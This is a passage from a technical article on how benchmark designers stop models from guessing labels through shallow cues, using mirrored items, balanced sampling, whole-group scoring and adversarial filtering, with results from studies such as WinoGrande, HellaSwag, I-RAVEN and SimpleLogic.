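The paper's linear bag-of-words baseline is additive. It learns a vector for each symbol, averages the vectors in each formula, and takes a weighted sum of the two averages. It scored 51.4% on the main test set, which the paper calls "easy", so these averages gave it very little help in predicting the label.

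### What the guarantee leaves out

Neither argument covers joint features. In the mirrored data, the conclusion still introduces an average of 1.25 new variables in true items and 1.60 in false ones. This gap of 0.35 is smaller than the 0.59 under random sampling. A conclusion that mentions a variable missing from the premise is harder to entail because it has to hold whichever value that variable takes.

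In an extreme case, A1 and B1 are both p, and A2 and B2 are both q. Then p entails p, q entails q, and neither entails the other, so the group meets all four conditions. But a model that answered "false" whenever the conclusion contained a variable missing from the premise would get every item right. The same rule is useless in the paper's example, because q is new in the conclusion of one true item and one false item. A designer could prevent this by keeping only groups whose four formulas use the same variables, though other joint features might still give away answers.

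A second baseline gives some idea of how much they matter. It passes the same averaged vectors that the linear model uses through a small neural network, which can compare the two sides. It scored 57.1% on the easy test and 51.0% on a harder one with longer formulas. (These figures are from the results table; the running text gives slightly higher ones.) Evans and colleagues conclude that a few exploitable regularities remain but don't identify them. New variables are an obvious candidate.

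Other scores on the test should be compared with this baseline. A Transformer trained from scratch got 56.8%, which is no better than counting symbols, though it could be mistaken for weak reasoning if compared with 50%. The best model, whose design follows the definition of entailment, got 98.6%. These results are for small networks from 2018 and don't show what models can do now. They do show that mirrored items can be solved and that 50% isn't always the right comparison for a score.

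Two of the paper's test sets are less protected against sentences that give away the label. The "massive" set has 2,230 items with very long formulas, and the "exam" set has 100 items based on logic textbooks. For both, Evans and colleagues took true entailments, altered the conclusions and checked that the premises no longer entailed them. A premise that appears with both versions of a conclusion still doesn't reveal the label. But the original conclusion appears only in a true item and the altered one only in a false item, so a model could learn to recognise alterations.

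Both baselines scored about 50% on the massive set, but this is weak reassurance because they had trained on the four-formula data, which contains no altered conclusions.

### Mirrored arguments and claims

No program can search ordinary language for groups like these, so people usually have to write the mirrored items. Niven and Kao could do this with little effort for the argument task, because its designers had written each wrong warrant to support the opposite claim. In one item, the claim is that Google is not a harmful monopoly, and the reason is that people can choose not to use it. The correct warrant is that other search engines do not redirect to Google, and the wrong one is that they all do. If the claim becomes "Google is a harmful monopoly", the two warrants swap labels.

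Adding such a copy of every item makes each warrant right once and wrong once, so "not" no longer helps. On this test, BERT's best score fell to 53% and its median fell from 71% to about 50%. When it was given only the warrants, its best run scored 50.2%. It did no better when it was also given the reason, as expected, because the reason is also the same in both copies.

Only the claim changes, so any remaining cue has to involve it. Niven and Kao found cues of this kind, joint patterns that a model could learn by training on mirrored items.

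In *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models* (2019), Schuster, Shah and colleagues mirrored both parts of each item, as in the logic test. They used FEVER, an English fact-checking dataset with evidence from Wikipedia. Writers had often produced false claims by negating true ones, so 83% of the occurrences of "did not" in the training claims had the label "refuted". According to *Elastic weight consolidation for better bias inoculation* (2020), a model classified 79% of FEVER's supported and refuted items correctly from the claims alone, and 92% when it also had the evidence.

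For each of 239 claims with evidence, Schuster and colleagues wrote a new claim and new evidence about a contrary fact. Crossing the old and new sentences gives four items, or 956 in all:

| | Evidence describes Tim Roth as English | Evidence describes Tim Roth as American |
|---|---|---|
| "Tim Roth is an English actor" | Supported | Refuted |
| "Tim Roth is an American actor" | Refuted | Supported |

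Every word in a claim or piece of evidence now appears equally often under both labels. Three systems that scored 81% to 86% on FEVER's supported and refuted items scored 56% to 59% on the newly written pairs. *Learning from others' mistakes* (2020) reports a similar drop for BERT, from 85.6% to 55.1%. Training that discouraged BERT from using the cues raised the lower score to about 60%.

Schuster and colleagues attribute the drop to cues in the training data, and the claim-only results support this explanation. But the new evidence also contradicts what a model may have learned about real people, so a model that relied on what it had learned about Tim Roth would fail for that reason too. The labels seem sound, since two annotators agreed with them on 94% of a sample of 285 pairs.

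The joint feature in this example is whether the claim and the evidence share a nationality. The claim is supported when they do and refuted when they don't, so a model that only matched words would get all four items right. Other groups are less simple. It takes more than matching to see that "Magic Johnson played for the Lakers" is refuted by evidence that he played for the Giants and no other team.

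### New premises and new images

Many tasks have no claim that can be negated to make a mirrored item. COPA, a test of causal reasoning, gives a premise and asks which of two alternatives is its more plausible cause or effect. *When Choosing Plausible Alternatives, Clever Hans can be Clever* (2019) describes how five writers mirrored its 500 training items by inventing new premises. For the premise "The stain came out of the shirt", the more plausible cause is "I bleached the shirt" rather than "I patched the shirt". With the new premise "The shirt did not have a hole anymore", "I patched the shirt" becomes the right answer.

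The alternatives alone now carry no information about the answer. Before the change, a model given only the alternatives averaged 59.6%. Associations between premise and alternative remain, since stains often occur in texts about bleach and holes in texts about patches. The writers had instructions to avoid such direct associations, but this is hard in a task about plausible causes. Older methods that measured only how strongly words in the premise and the alternatives co-occur reached 71.4% on COPA.

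Some of the new items were also harder to agree on. One original premise was "I received a package in the mail", and its mirror was "I received someone's package in the mail". In a sample of 100 items from each version, the majority answer of three crowd workers was right on all of the originals and 97% of the balanced set. However, agreement among the workers fell from 0.97 to 0.80 on Fleiss' kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement.

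Balanced COPA mirrors the training set and leaves the test set unchanged, so its results show how mirroring affects what models learn. BERT trained on the original items scored 83.9% on test items that a model could solve without seeing the premise and 71.9% on the rest. After training on the mirrored set, it scored 74.7% and 74.4%, so it no longer benefited from the cues but could still do the task fairly well.

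This result is better than the one on arguments, where BERT fell to chance. The paper on Balanced COPA suggests that arguments are harder and that BERT was bad at handling negation. If BERT treated a claim and its negation alike, it would choose the same warrant both times and score 50% whatever else it understood. Niven and Kao's main test also differed in design, because it used a model trained with the cues still in place. A score at chance on mirrored items shows that the old cues no longer work, but the model may also be bad at handling the change used to mirror the items, such as negation.

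For a question about a picture to appear with two different answers, it needs a second picture. In the first version of VQA, a large dataset of questions about pictures, "tennis" was the answer to 41% of questions beginning "What sport is". Goyal, Khot and colleagues (2016) explain in *Making the V in VQA Matter* why evening out the answers over the whole dataset would not have been enough. The answer was "yes" for 98% of questions beginning "Is there a clock" and "no" for 69% of those beginning "Is the man standing". Even if "yes" and "no" were equally common overall, a model could often guess the answer from how the question began.

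They therefore balanced each question separately. Crowd workers saw the question with 24 images similar to the original and picked one for which the question made sense but had a different answer. Ten other workers then answered the question for the new image. For 22% of questions, the first workers found no suitable image, often because the concept was rare, such as a banana that isn't yellow. In about 9% of cases, the new answer was the same as the old one.

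A model trained on the original data without images scored 48.2% on the old validation set and 41.4% on the new one. Even perfect pairs would not have lowered its score to the 24% earned by always giving the most common answer. A question such as "What sport is this?" narrows the options, and a model that always says "tennis" can still be right for one image in each pair. When there are many possible answers, pairing limits a question-only model to about 50% but doesn't guarantee a lower score.

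Hessel and Lee (2020), in *Does my multimodal model learn cross-modal interactions?*, measured how much a model gains on this dataset by combining the question with the image. They ran the model on every question with every image, including mismatched ones, then averaged the scores for each question over all images and for each image over all questions. Adding the two averages and subtracting the overall mean gives the closest additive approximation to the model, of the form a(A) + b(B). On the balanced VQA data, the model LXMERT scored 70.3% and its additive version 40.5%, so about 30 points depended on the combination.

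Image generators can now produce substitutes for the missing photographs. *Probing Visual Language Priors in VLMs* (2025) presents 300 questions with three images each. One image fits the answer the question suggests, and the other two, made with image generators, contradict it.

### Scoring the whole group

Mirrored items also allow a stricter score. Elazar, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Back to Square One*, give each group the score of its worst item, so a model earns credit only if it gets every item right. On the four-formula groups from the logic test, this affects guessing strategies as follows:

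| Strategy | Items right | Whole groups right |
|---|---|---|
| Flipping a coin for each item | 50% on average | 6.25% on average |
| Any fixed rule based on one formula | 50% | 0% |
| Any additive score with a threshold | At most 75% | 0% |
| The new-variable rule, on the group made of p and q | 100% | 100% |

A one-sided rule always gets one of two mirrored items wrong, so it solves fewer pairs than coin flipping. Additive models lose the advantage they could have had if items were scored individually, but joint features are unaffected. Elazar and colleagues note the same limitation in their own method, which still counts a group as solved if shortcuts solve every item in it.

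One study applied the method to Winograd schemas, which are pairs of sentences in which changing one word changes what a pronoun refers to. In "The trophy doesn't fit into the brown suitcase because it is too large", "it" refers to the trophy, but if "large" is changed to "small", "it" refers to the suitcase. The model RoBERTa got 89.7% of the sentences right, but it got both sentences right in only 79.4% of the pairs. When it received only the part of each sentence containing the pronoun, it scored 64.9% by sentence and 33.9% by pair. Random guessing would score 50% and 25%, so scoring by pair reduced the benefit of shortcuts but didn't eliminate it.

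The gap between item and group scores can be much larger. CONDAQA, a reading test by Ravichander, Gardner and Marasović (2022), asks each question about an original passage containing a negation and about three edited versions of that passage. One edit rephrases the negation, another changes what it applies to, and the last reverses it. Giving the most common answer every time scores 47.8% by item and 1.4% by group. The best model they tested scored 73.3% by item and 42.2% by group, and humans scored 91.9% and 81.6%.

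These human scores show that ambiguous items and careless mistakes also lower a group score more than they lower item accuracy. If errors were independent, 91.9% item accuracy would produce only about 71% of groups fully correct. The actual figure is higher because errors cluster in the same groups, so item accuracy alone does not determine the group score.

Goyal and colleagues had already scored VQA by complete pairs. One model scored 50.3% on individual items in the balanced data but answered correctly for both images in only 13.5% of pairs. It gave the same answer to both images in 59.9% of pairs. Training on the balanced data raised the share of correct pairs to 17.7%.

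The chance level depends on the scoring rule. In *Winoground* (2022), each group has two images and two captions made of the same words in different orders. A model rates how well each caption fits each image, and it passes only if it rates both correct combinations higher than both wrong ones. Random ratings put the two correct combinations on top one time in six, so chance is about 17%. An additive model scores zero because its totals for the correct and the wrong combinations are equal. *Test-Time Matching* (2025) describes such groups as typical of benchmarks that test how models match images with captions.

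### Testing only one side of a pair

A benchmark can omit the opposite case entirely. In February 2026, a question spread on social media asking whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. Many chatbots recommended walking, although the car has to be there. Benchmarks soon collected similar questions and counted correct answers. But a model that has only learned to prefer the cautious option would also answer "drive". To distinguish such a model from one that recognises the hidden constraint, *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also included questions without that constraint, such as one about walking to the car wash to buy a gift card.

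Li and colleagues' benchmark, CORE-100, has 100 scenarios, each in two versions that differ by a small edit. In one scenario, replacing "couch" with "lamp" makes the object light enough to carry. Five people rated each version, and Li and colleagues kept only the scenarios in which the edit reversed which action the raters preferred.

Let p_A be the share of cautious answers when the constraint applies, and p_R the share when it doesn't. Selectivity is S = p_A − p_R, and accuracy over both versions is (1 + S)/2. A model that always chooses the cautious action scores 100% on a test made only of constrained questions, but its selectivity is 0, so it scores 50% on the complete pairs.

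No model was that extreme, but all ten models in the study, tested as they stood in July 2026, looked better on the constrained questions alone. These are some of the results:

| | Cautious when the constraint applies | Cautious when it doesn't | Accuracy over both |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% | 93.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% | 90.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% | 80.5% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 39% | 70.5% |
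| Human raters | 96% | 10% | 93.3% |

Claude Opus 4.6 came first on the constrained questions and fourth on the pairs. The human figures somewhat overstate human performance, because the same ratings were used to decide which scenarios to keep.

One-sided tests can also hide the harm an attempted fix does. Li and colleagues asked DeepSeek R1 to imagine that the most salient object or place in the question was unavailable. Its accuracy on constrained questions hardly changed, but the share of needlessly cautious answers rose by 31 percentage points.

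Grading can reintroduce the bias even when the test includes both versions. Li and colleagues had GPT-5.4 grade 480 responses whose correctness they already knew. When its instructions described the hidden constraint, it marked 95 of 96 correct answers to the unconstrained versions as wrong. Given only the question, the correct answer and the response, it graded all 480 correctly.

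## Sampling from a generator so that labels do not follow countable features

Some generators cannot produce mirrored items like the four-formula groups of the entailment test. A designer can still balance a feature by rejection sampling, which means generating more items than the test needs and discarding some of them.

### Discarding items within bins

Suppose a program has written several thousand logic puzzles, and the long ones tend to be labeled true. The designer sorts them into bins by length and keeps equal numbers of true and false puzzles in each bin. If a bin contains 300 true and 100 false puzzles, the designer keeps all the false ones and a random third of the true ones, which leaves 200. Once every bin is balanced, a model can no longer guess the label from the length.

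Let p be the share of true items in a bin. The rarer label makes up min(p, 1 − p) of the items, and the designer keeps an equal number with the other label, so the retained share is

2 · min(p, 1 − p)

This gives 2 × 0.25 = 0.5 for the bin above. A bin with 90% true items keeps a fifth of them, and a bin with only one label keeps none. In the invented test from the first section, the items with and without "not" form two bins, each split 70 to 30, so 120 of the 200 items would remain. A designer with a generator can replace the lost items, but has to generate 1/(2 · min(p, 1 − p)) times as many items as the bin should hold in the end.

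To balance several features together, the designer needs a cell for every combination of their values. Ten yes-or-no features make 2¹⁰ = 1,024 cells. If 1,000 items fall into these cells at random, about 386 cells stay empty and about 377 hold a single item, which must be discarded because it has no partner with the opposite label. On average, only about 320 of the 1,000 items remain, even if none of the ten features is related to the label. Real features are also correlated (a long puzzle tends to have more of everything), so items concentrate in some cells and leave more of the others empty.

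### Two ways to sample the same puzzles

*On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2022) studies how sampling affects a family of puzzles called SimpleLogic. Each puzzle contains facts ("Alice is tender"), rules ("If tender, then hypocritical"), and a question about whether Alice has some further property. The answer is "true" if that property follows from the facts and rules, and "false" otherwise. The properties are adjectives from a list of 150, and their meanings don't affect the answer. A puzzle uses 5 to 30 adjectives and at most four rules per adjective, and takes up to six steps to solve.

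Drawing uniformly from all possible puzzles would not work, because over 99.99% of them have the maximum of 30 adjectives and 120 rules. Zhang and colleagues therefore wrote two samplers:

- The rule-first sampler picks how many adjectives, facts and rules to use, fills them in at random and chooses a question. It then computes the label by forward chaining, which means applying the rules to the known facts until nothing new follows.
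- The label-first sampler arranges the adjectives in layers and declares each one true or false. It then writes rules that link adjectives with the same label in neighbouring layers, and turns the true adjectives in the first layer into facts. Finally it adds random rules, leaving out any that would derive a false adjective from true ones.

Each sampler can produce any puzzle in the family. Zhang and colleagues drew 560,000 puzzles from each, with equal numbers at every depth (the number of steps required), and trained BERT on them. They also trained it on both kinds together and tested it on a variant of the label-first sampler that creates more alternative proofs. These are the accuracies at three depths:

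| Training puzzles | Test puzzles | 0 steps | 3 steps | 6 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-first | Rule-first | 99.9% | 99.3% | 95.5% |
| Rule-first | Label-first | 99.8% | 96.0% | 57.3% |
| Label-first | Label-first | 100.0% | 99.9% | 99.0% |
| Label-first | Rule-first | 97.3% | 54.2% | 69.2% |
| Both | Both | 99.9% | 99.4% | 95.6% |
| Both | Label-first variant | 98.1% | 80.3% | 55.2% |

The rules of logic are the same in every row, so a model that had learned to apply them would not lose 38 points when the sampler changed. BERT was large enough for the task. Zhang and colleagues set its weights by hand to carry out forward chaining, and this version solved every puzzle of up to ten steps. A designer who used one sampler for both training and testing would have seen scores above 95% and concluded that the model could reason.

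### Why the number of rules predicts the label

Adding a rule to a puzzle can make more conclusions provable and never makes any unprovable, so puzzles with more rules are more often labeled true. Among the rule-first puzzles, about half of those with 38 rules were labeled true, compared with 92.7% of those with 80. Extra facts also make a true label more likely, while extra conditions in the rules make it less likely, because a rule applies only when all its conditions hold.

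These cues come from the logic itself, as do those in randomly sampled entailment pairs. Zhang and colleagues found them with both samplers and with uniform sampling. But the exact relation between the number of rules and the label differs between samplers, which would explain why a model that relies on it fails when the sampler changes.

They then removed this one cue by rejection sampling. Of the 2,322 puzzles with 80 rules, only 7.3% were false, so balancing the labels would leave 2 × 0.073 × 2,322 = 339. Of the 6,860 puzzles with 38 rules, 6,822 would remain. The sampling therefore changes the mix of puzzles. Those with 38 rules were about three times as common as those with 80 before sampling, and would be about twenty times as common afterwards.

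Zhang and colleagues therefore also required that the distribution of rule counts and the size of the dataset stay the same, so they had to generate puzzles until even the most unbalanced bin had enough of both labels. For puzzles with up to 80 rules, which make up 90% of the dataset, they had to generate 5.6 million puzzles, ten times the original number. This took 20 hours on a 40-core machine. Going up to 110 rules would have taken over 100 times the original number, so they left the 10% of puzzles with more than 80 rules unbalanced.

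Balancing affected both the test scores and what BERT learned. These are its accuracies on six-step puzzles:

| Training puzzles | Rule-first test | Balanced rule-first test | Label-first test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-first | 95.5% | 88.3% | 57.3% |
| Balanced rule-first | 97.0% | 94.4% | 68.1% |

The model trained on unbalanced puzzles lost 7.2 points when the test was balanced. Zhang and colleagues write that this can only mean the model was using the number of rules. That claim is slightly too strong, because the model trained on balanced puzzles also lost 2.6 points, so the balanced test is probably a little harder for other reasons. The number of rules may account for the remaining 4.6 points. Training on balanced puzzles added about 11 points on the label-first test, but the resulting 68.1% is far below the same model's score on puzzles from its own sampler.

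### Removing several cues at once

The cost of rejection sampling grows quickly as features are combined. Zhang and colleagues took one value of each of three features and computed how many times more puzzles they would need in order to balance that single cell:

| Puzzles in the cell | Share that are true | Times more puzzles needed |
|---|---|---|
| 15 facts | 90.8% | 5.5 |
| 15 facts, average rule length 2.65–2.75 | 97.5% | 20.0 |
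| 15 facts, the same rule length, 58 rules | 99.1% | 55.6 |

Rule length is the number of adjectives in a rule, and each fact counts as a rule of length one. The multipliers are again 1/(2 · min(p, 1 − p)), and they are lower bounds because other cells may be more unbalanced. Zhang and colleagues conclude that removing all such features jointly is infeasible. Besides the extra sampling required, they argue that there are countless features, some too complex for a person to think of, and that any two can combine into a third.

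The argument about computing time is weaker for test sets. Zhang and colleagues wanted over half a million training puzzles, but a test might need only 1,000. Their machine could generate 100,000 candidates for that test in about 20 minutes at the rate they report, so a designer can balance a few known features together. The argument about unknown features applies to tests of any size.

### Equal labels for every set of rules

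In SimpleLogic, "false" only means that the statement can't be proved. Sanyal, Liao and Ren (2022) built *ROBUSTLR*, a benchmark that allows "not" and has three labels: "true" if the statement follows from the facts and rules, "false" if its negation follows, and "unknown" if neither does. They adapted the label-first sampler and used negation to balance it. If the rules prove that Charlie is round, then "Charlie is round" is a true item and "Charlie is not round" is a false one.

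Sanyal and colleagues generated equal numbers of true and false statements for each set of facts and rules, so the number of rules, or any other property of the set alone, can't distinguish the two labels. Negating a true statement makes it false, but an unknown statement stays unknown when negated, so they controlled for unknown statements by generating extra sets and discarding any with a skewed mix of labels.

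They then plotted the labels against seven counts: rules, facts, facts with a negation, rules with "not", rules with "and", rules with "or", and statements with a negation. They saw no significant bias, but they claim only that the filter removes some count-based cues.

The benchmark's main tests make small edits to the rules, such as adding a condition. RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, scored almost perfectly on unedited items from its training distribution. On edited items, its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, averaged 0.47 out of 1. When Sanyal and colleagues removed items labeled "unknown" from training and testing, the average rose to 0.83. They take the remaining gap as evidence that statistical cues aren't the only reason for failure, because having exactly equal numbers of each label supposedly left no such cues to learn.

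But equal numbers of each label in each set don't rule out joint features. In the version without unknown items, every statement is either provable or the negation of something provable. For a statement about whether Charlie is round, a model could find the fact or rule that concludes something about this and check whether "not" appears in both or neither, without working out whether the rule applies. RoBERTa can't have learned this shortcut reliably, since it would also solve most of the edited items. Still, the data contained a shortcut that the seven counts could not detect.

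### Sampling the wrong options

A generator for a multiple-choice test has to produce wrong answers as well as right ones. RAVEN, a 2019 dataset, contains visual puzzles in the style of an IQ test. Each puzzle shows a three-by-three grid of shapes with the last panel missing, and the model picks the missing panel from eight options. The generator made each wrong option by changing one attribute of the right one, such as its shape, size or colour.

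This method gives the answer away. Suppose the right option is a large black triangle, and of the seven wrong options, three differ from it only in colour, two only in size and two only in shape. Five of the eight options are then black, six are large and six are triangles. A model that picks the most common value of each attribute chooses the large black triangle without using the grid.

Hu, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Stratified Rule-Aware Network for Abstract Visual Reasoning*, tested this by training models on the options alone. They also created I-RAVEN, which keeps the grids but generates new options by repeated doubling. The generator starts with the right answer and adds a copy with one attribute changed. It then copies both with a second attribute changed, and copies all four with a third changed. In the example, the eight options would be every combination of two shapes, two sizes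 and two colours. Each value appears in four of them, so a majority vote among the options is always tied.

| Model | What it saw | RAVEN | I-RAVEN |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | Options only | 71.9% | 12.2% |
| CoPINet | Options only | 94.2% | 14.2% |
| CoPINet | Grid and options | 91.4% | 46.1% |

Chance accuracy is 12.5%. CoPINet was designed for these puzzles and compares the options with one another, so it is well suited to finding the odd one out or, here, the most typical one. On RAVEN it did slightly better without the grid than with it. Its 46.1% on I-RAVEN is well above chance, so it could use the grid to some extent, but nobody could have inferred this from its RAVEN score. Hu and colleagues did not need rejection sampling here, because the designer of a test can choose the wrong options freely.

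### Smoothing the distribution of answers

Questions with many possible answers need a different approach. *GQA* (2019) introduced 22 million questions that a program generated from detailed descriptions of photographs. Before balancing, the frequency of each answer reflected how common it was in the photographs, so a model could often guess an object's colour or material from its name.

The designers sorted the questions into groups, first broadly (all questions about colour) and then narrowly (questions about the colour of apples). In each group they discarded questions with the most common answers until those answers were closer in frequency to the others. They limited the ratio between the frequencies of neighbouring answers in the ranking, so the most common answer stayed the most common. The entropy of the answers, a measure of how evenly they are spread, rose by 72%.

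The designers deliberately stopped short of full balance to keep some real-world tendencies. A model that saw only the questions still scored 41.1%, compared with 54.1% for the best model with images and 89.3% for people. The question-only model scored 61.9% on questions with two possible answers. On open questions it scored 22.7%, not much above the 17.0% from always giving the most common answer in the narrow group.

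Later datasets use the same idea with their own targets. *AGQA* (2021), which asks about videos, deletes questions until both answers to two-option questions are equally common in each content category. For open questions, it limits the most common fifth of the answers to 30% of the questions. *ReasonVQA* (2025) keeps the ten most frequent answers for each property and then repeatedly trims the most common ones.

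### Balancing by label and depth alone

Many logic tests in 2026 balance much less than this. Canoğlu and Qara (2026), in *Prove What You Can*, evaluate language models on subsets of existing benchmarks. From ProofWriter, a set of generated rule puzzles, they draw 225 items, 75 per label and 45 at each depth from one to five. Their subsets of PrOntoQA and ProverQA also have equal numbers of items per label. They do not describe balancing the number of rules, facts or negations. Gabriel and Wang (2026), in *From Natural Language to Executable Narsese*, derive 1,000 items from ProverQA and balance them roughly by the number of reasoning steps, with 400 easy, 300 medium and 300 hard items.

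Balancing by depth prevents short puzzles from dominating the score, but designers first have to define depth for statements that have no proof. Zhang and colleagues measured it by searching backwards from the question until every route failed. Vompa and Tammet (2026), in *The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers*, found that this leaves a cue to the label, because the unprovable items were mostly shallow when depth was measured forwards, as the number of rounds of rule application until nothing new followed. They therefore balanced on the forward measure and kept 500 test items for each combination of depth and label.

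Other cues remained in their rule-first puzzles. The label had a correlation of 0.277 with the number of rules and 0.431 with the number of times the queried property appeared. The second cue also follows from the logic, since a property that isn't a given fact can be proved only if some rule concludes it. Vompa and Tammet added an edited version of each puzzle with the opposite label, for instance by removing a rule that the proof needed and adding a similar one that didn't help. In the combined data, the two correlations fell to 0.019 and 0.078.

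However, part of this improvement comes from opposite correlations in the original and edited puzzles cancelling out. Among the edited puzzles alone, the correlations were −0.247 and −0.298, so the cues had reversed rather than disappeared. A model that could tell edited puzzles from original ones could still use the counts in both halves. Vompa and Tammet acknowledge that models may exploit more complex features or artefacts of the editing.

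The depth labels can also be wrong. Generators usually build a proof of the desired length into each puzzle, but the puzzle may have other proofs. In *Certify What You Plant*, Juran, Kachler and Sileo (2026) counted the steps that every proof of a puzzle must include. Five-step puzzles averaged 4.7 such steps in ProofWriter but only 2.1 in FLD×2, another generated dataset. In 8% of ProverQA's easy items and 54% of its hard ones, the conclusion followed from fewer premises than the official solution cites. The stated number of steps is therefore an unreliable basis for balancing ProverQA items. Juran and colleagues also built puzzles in which every planned step was necessary, but these had their own label shortcut, which the researchers had to balance separately.

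Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026) take balancing further in *Bad Genius* with Syn-Ledger, a synthetic document-search benchmark in which a model must find two documents among twelve and calculate an answer from the amounts in them. They varied five features of each document: its file name, folder depth, search rank, format, and where the relevant records appear in it. In one version, seven eighths of the documents with the evidence had the favourable value of each feature, such as a short name or a high search rank.

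In the balanced version, one evidence document and five irrelevant ones share a combination of values. The other six documents, also one with evidence and five without, have the opposite value of all five features. Over 32 tasks, the first evidence document has each of the 2⁵ = 32 combinations once, so each combination belongs to 2 of the 64 evidence documents and 10 of the 320 irrelevant ones. For every combination, one document in six contains evidence, so neither a single feature nor any interaction among the five helps to find it.

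A file's name and folder don't affect the sums in it, so Zhu and colleagues could assign names and folders freely and fill every cell without discarding anything. The number of rules in a logic puzzle, by contrast, is part of the problem.

With the same model, instructions and tools, accuracy was 81.9% on the version with the cues and 15.2% on the balanced one. Part of this drop is due to the balanced version requiring more search steps. The model can open files at most six times per task and sees half of a document each time. In the balanced version, half of the evidence is in the second half of a document, compared with an eighth in the other version. After Zhu and colleagues optimised the instructions and search strategy with a method that penalises reliance on such cues, accuracy on the balanced version rose to 38.3%.

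## Removing the items that give themselves away

Many tests consist of a fixed set of questions that people wrote, so the designer cannot generate more to replace those that balancing discards. To repair such a test, the designer can score each item by how easily a chosen classifier predicts its answer, then delete the items with the highest scores. Researchers call this adversarial filtering, and they call the classifier the selecting model.

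Deleting items can change a model's score even if it removes no cues. A smaller test gives noisier results, and a model learns less if its training data also shrinks. Researchers therefore compare the balanced set with a random-removal control, a set made by deleting the same number of items at random. In the invented test, balancing "not" by deletion removes 80 items and brings the "not" rule down to 50%, whereas deleting 80 at random would leave it at about 70%.

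### Replacing wrong answers in SWAG and HellaSwag

Adversarial filtering began as a way to choose wrong answers. Zellers, Bisk and colleagues (2018) built *SWAG*, a set of 113,000 questions, from video captions. A model reads the start of a caption and picks the real ending from four options. A small language model generated 1,023 wrong endings for each caption. The researchers trained several simple classifiers on 80% of the captions to tell real endings from generated ones by their style. In the other 20%, they replaced wrong endings that the classifiers recognised with more convincing ones from the 1,023. They repeated this with new random splits until the classifiers' accuracy fell from about 60% to near chance.

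BERT soon scored over 86% on SWAG. In *HellaSwag*, Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019) found that BERT still reached 74.8% when it saw only the endings. The filter had removed the cues that its simple classifiers could detect, but BERT could use others.

HellaSwag used BERT as the selecting model and generated the wrong endings with GPT, a stronger language model than the old generator. The change of generator was essential, because with the old generator's endings, BERT's accuracy never fell below about 75%, however long the filter ran. With GPT's endings for the same kind of captions, it fell below 30% (chance is 25%). The finished benchmark also includes longer passages from how-to articles. BERT scored 47.3% on it and people scored 95.6%.

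This method keeps every question and its right answer, but it needs a generator of plausible wrong answers, and people have to check that none of them is right. It can also introduce a new cue, because people wrote the right answers and a machine wrote the wrong ones. The three algorithms below only delete items.

### AFLite and WinoGrande

Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues (2019), in *WinoGrande*, paid crowd workers to write questions modelled on Winograd schemas, with a blank in place of the pronoun. The workers wrote them in pairs, called twins. Other workers checked the questions and approved about 53,000. The researchers then filtered these with an algorithm called AFLite:

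1. They fine-tuned RoBERTa on 6,000 of the questions and discarded those. They then used it to turn each remaining question into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text. The embeddings stayed fixed from then on.
2. They drew 10,000 questions at random, trained a logistic regression to predict the right option from the embedding, and tested it on all the others. They did this 64 times with different random draws.
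3. They gave each question a predictability score, which is the share of correct predictions among the classifiers that had not trained on it.
4. They deleted the 500 questions with the highest scores, as long as those scores were at least 0.75.
5. They repeated steps 2 to 4 on the remaining questions until fewer than 500 reached 0.75.

At the start, about 50 of the 64 classifiers predict the answer to each question. If 45 of them are right, the question's score is 0.9 and it is likely to be removed. By the end, when about 12,000 questions remain, only about 12 classifiers predict each answer, so the scores are less reliable.

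The filtered dataset has 12,282 questions, or 28% of the 43,972 in the full release. Of these, 1,767 form the test set and 1,267 the validation set. The researchers released the deleted questions as extra training data.

One deleted pair describes a monkey that loved to play with balls but ignored blocks "because he found them exciting". In the other sentence of the pair, "dull" replaces "exciting". A model can match the positive word "exciting" to "loved" and the negative word "dull" to "ignored". Counting single words would not reveal this cue, because it depends on how two words combine. But it is debatable whether the cue is a mere shortcut, since a reader also infers from the monkey's love of playing with the balls that it found them exciting.

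AFLite scores each question separately, so it can delete one twin and keep the other. This undoes part of the protection that mirrored items provide. Sakaguchi and colleagues report that about a third of the remaining questions have no twin, while *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022) puts the share at slightly more than half. It also points out that many of the filtered sentences do not meet the original criteria for a Winograd schema.

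### How much AFLite lowered scores

RoBERTa scored 79.1% on the filtered test and people scored 94.0%. Given only the words next to the blank, RoBERTa scored 50.0%, which is chance. Sakaguchi and colleagues contrast the 79.1% with scores of around 90% on older tests of the same kind. They don't give RoBERTa's score on an unfiltered sample of their own questions, so the contrast doesn't isolate the effect of the filter. The gap between the new test and older ones was also temporary. By 2022 the best system on the public leaderboard had reached 91.2%, according to *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*. *WinoWhat* (2025) lists 87.5% for GPT-4 given only a few examples.

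They did use random removal as a control for a different measure. They compared the embeddings of questions whose answer was the first option with those whose answer was the second, along the direction in which embeddings varied most. The KL divergence between the two groups, which is 0 when two distributions are identical, was 2.53 before filtering. Random removal left it at 2.51, a filter based on word-label associations lowered it to 2.42, and AFLite lowered it to 0.12. But AFLite had an advantage on this measure because it had selected questions using the same embeddings.

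RoBERTa scored 79.1% after training on 40,938 questions, most of which AFLite had rejected for the test. Training on a random quarter of them (10,234) gave 74.7%, but training on only the 9,248 questions that passed the filter left it at chance. The rejected questions must therefore have contained something that helped on the test, either useful lessons about the task or cues that the filter had missed.

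Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*, explain why AFLite works in rounds. Ideally, it would find the subset, of at least a given size, on which the classifiers' held-out accuracy is lowest, but there are far too many subsets to check. This accuracy is the average of the items' predictability scores, so deleting the highest-scoring items is a reasonable approximation. Each deletion changes how predictable the other items are, so AFLite recomputes the scores in each round.

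They first tested AFLite on artificial data in which they had planted cues. The task was to classify points in concentric regions, which a straight line cannot separate. For 75% of the points, they added numbers that gave away the class. In the version with the widest separation, AFLite removed most of the planted cue and left the task solvable. Filtering lowered a linear classifier's accuracy from 83.5% to 50.7%, while the accuracy of a classifier that could draw curved boundaries fell only from 97.0% to 90.7%.

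With real text, nobody knows in advance which items depend on cues. These are the results for SNLI:

| | Full SNLI | Random subset | Filtered with AFLite |
|---|---|---|---|
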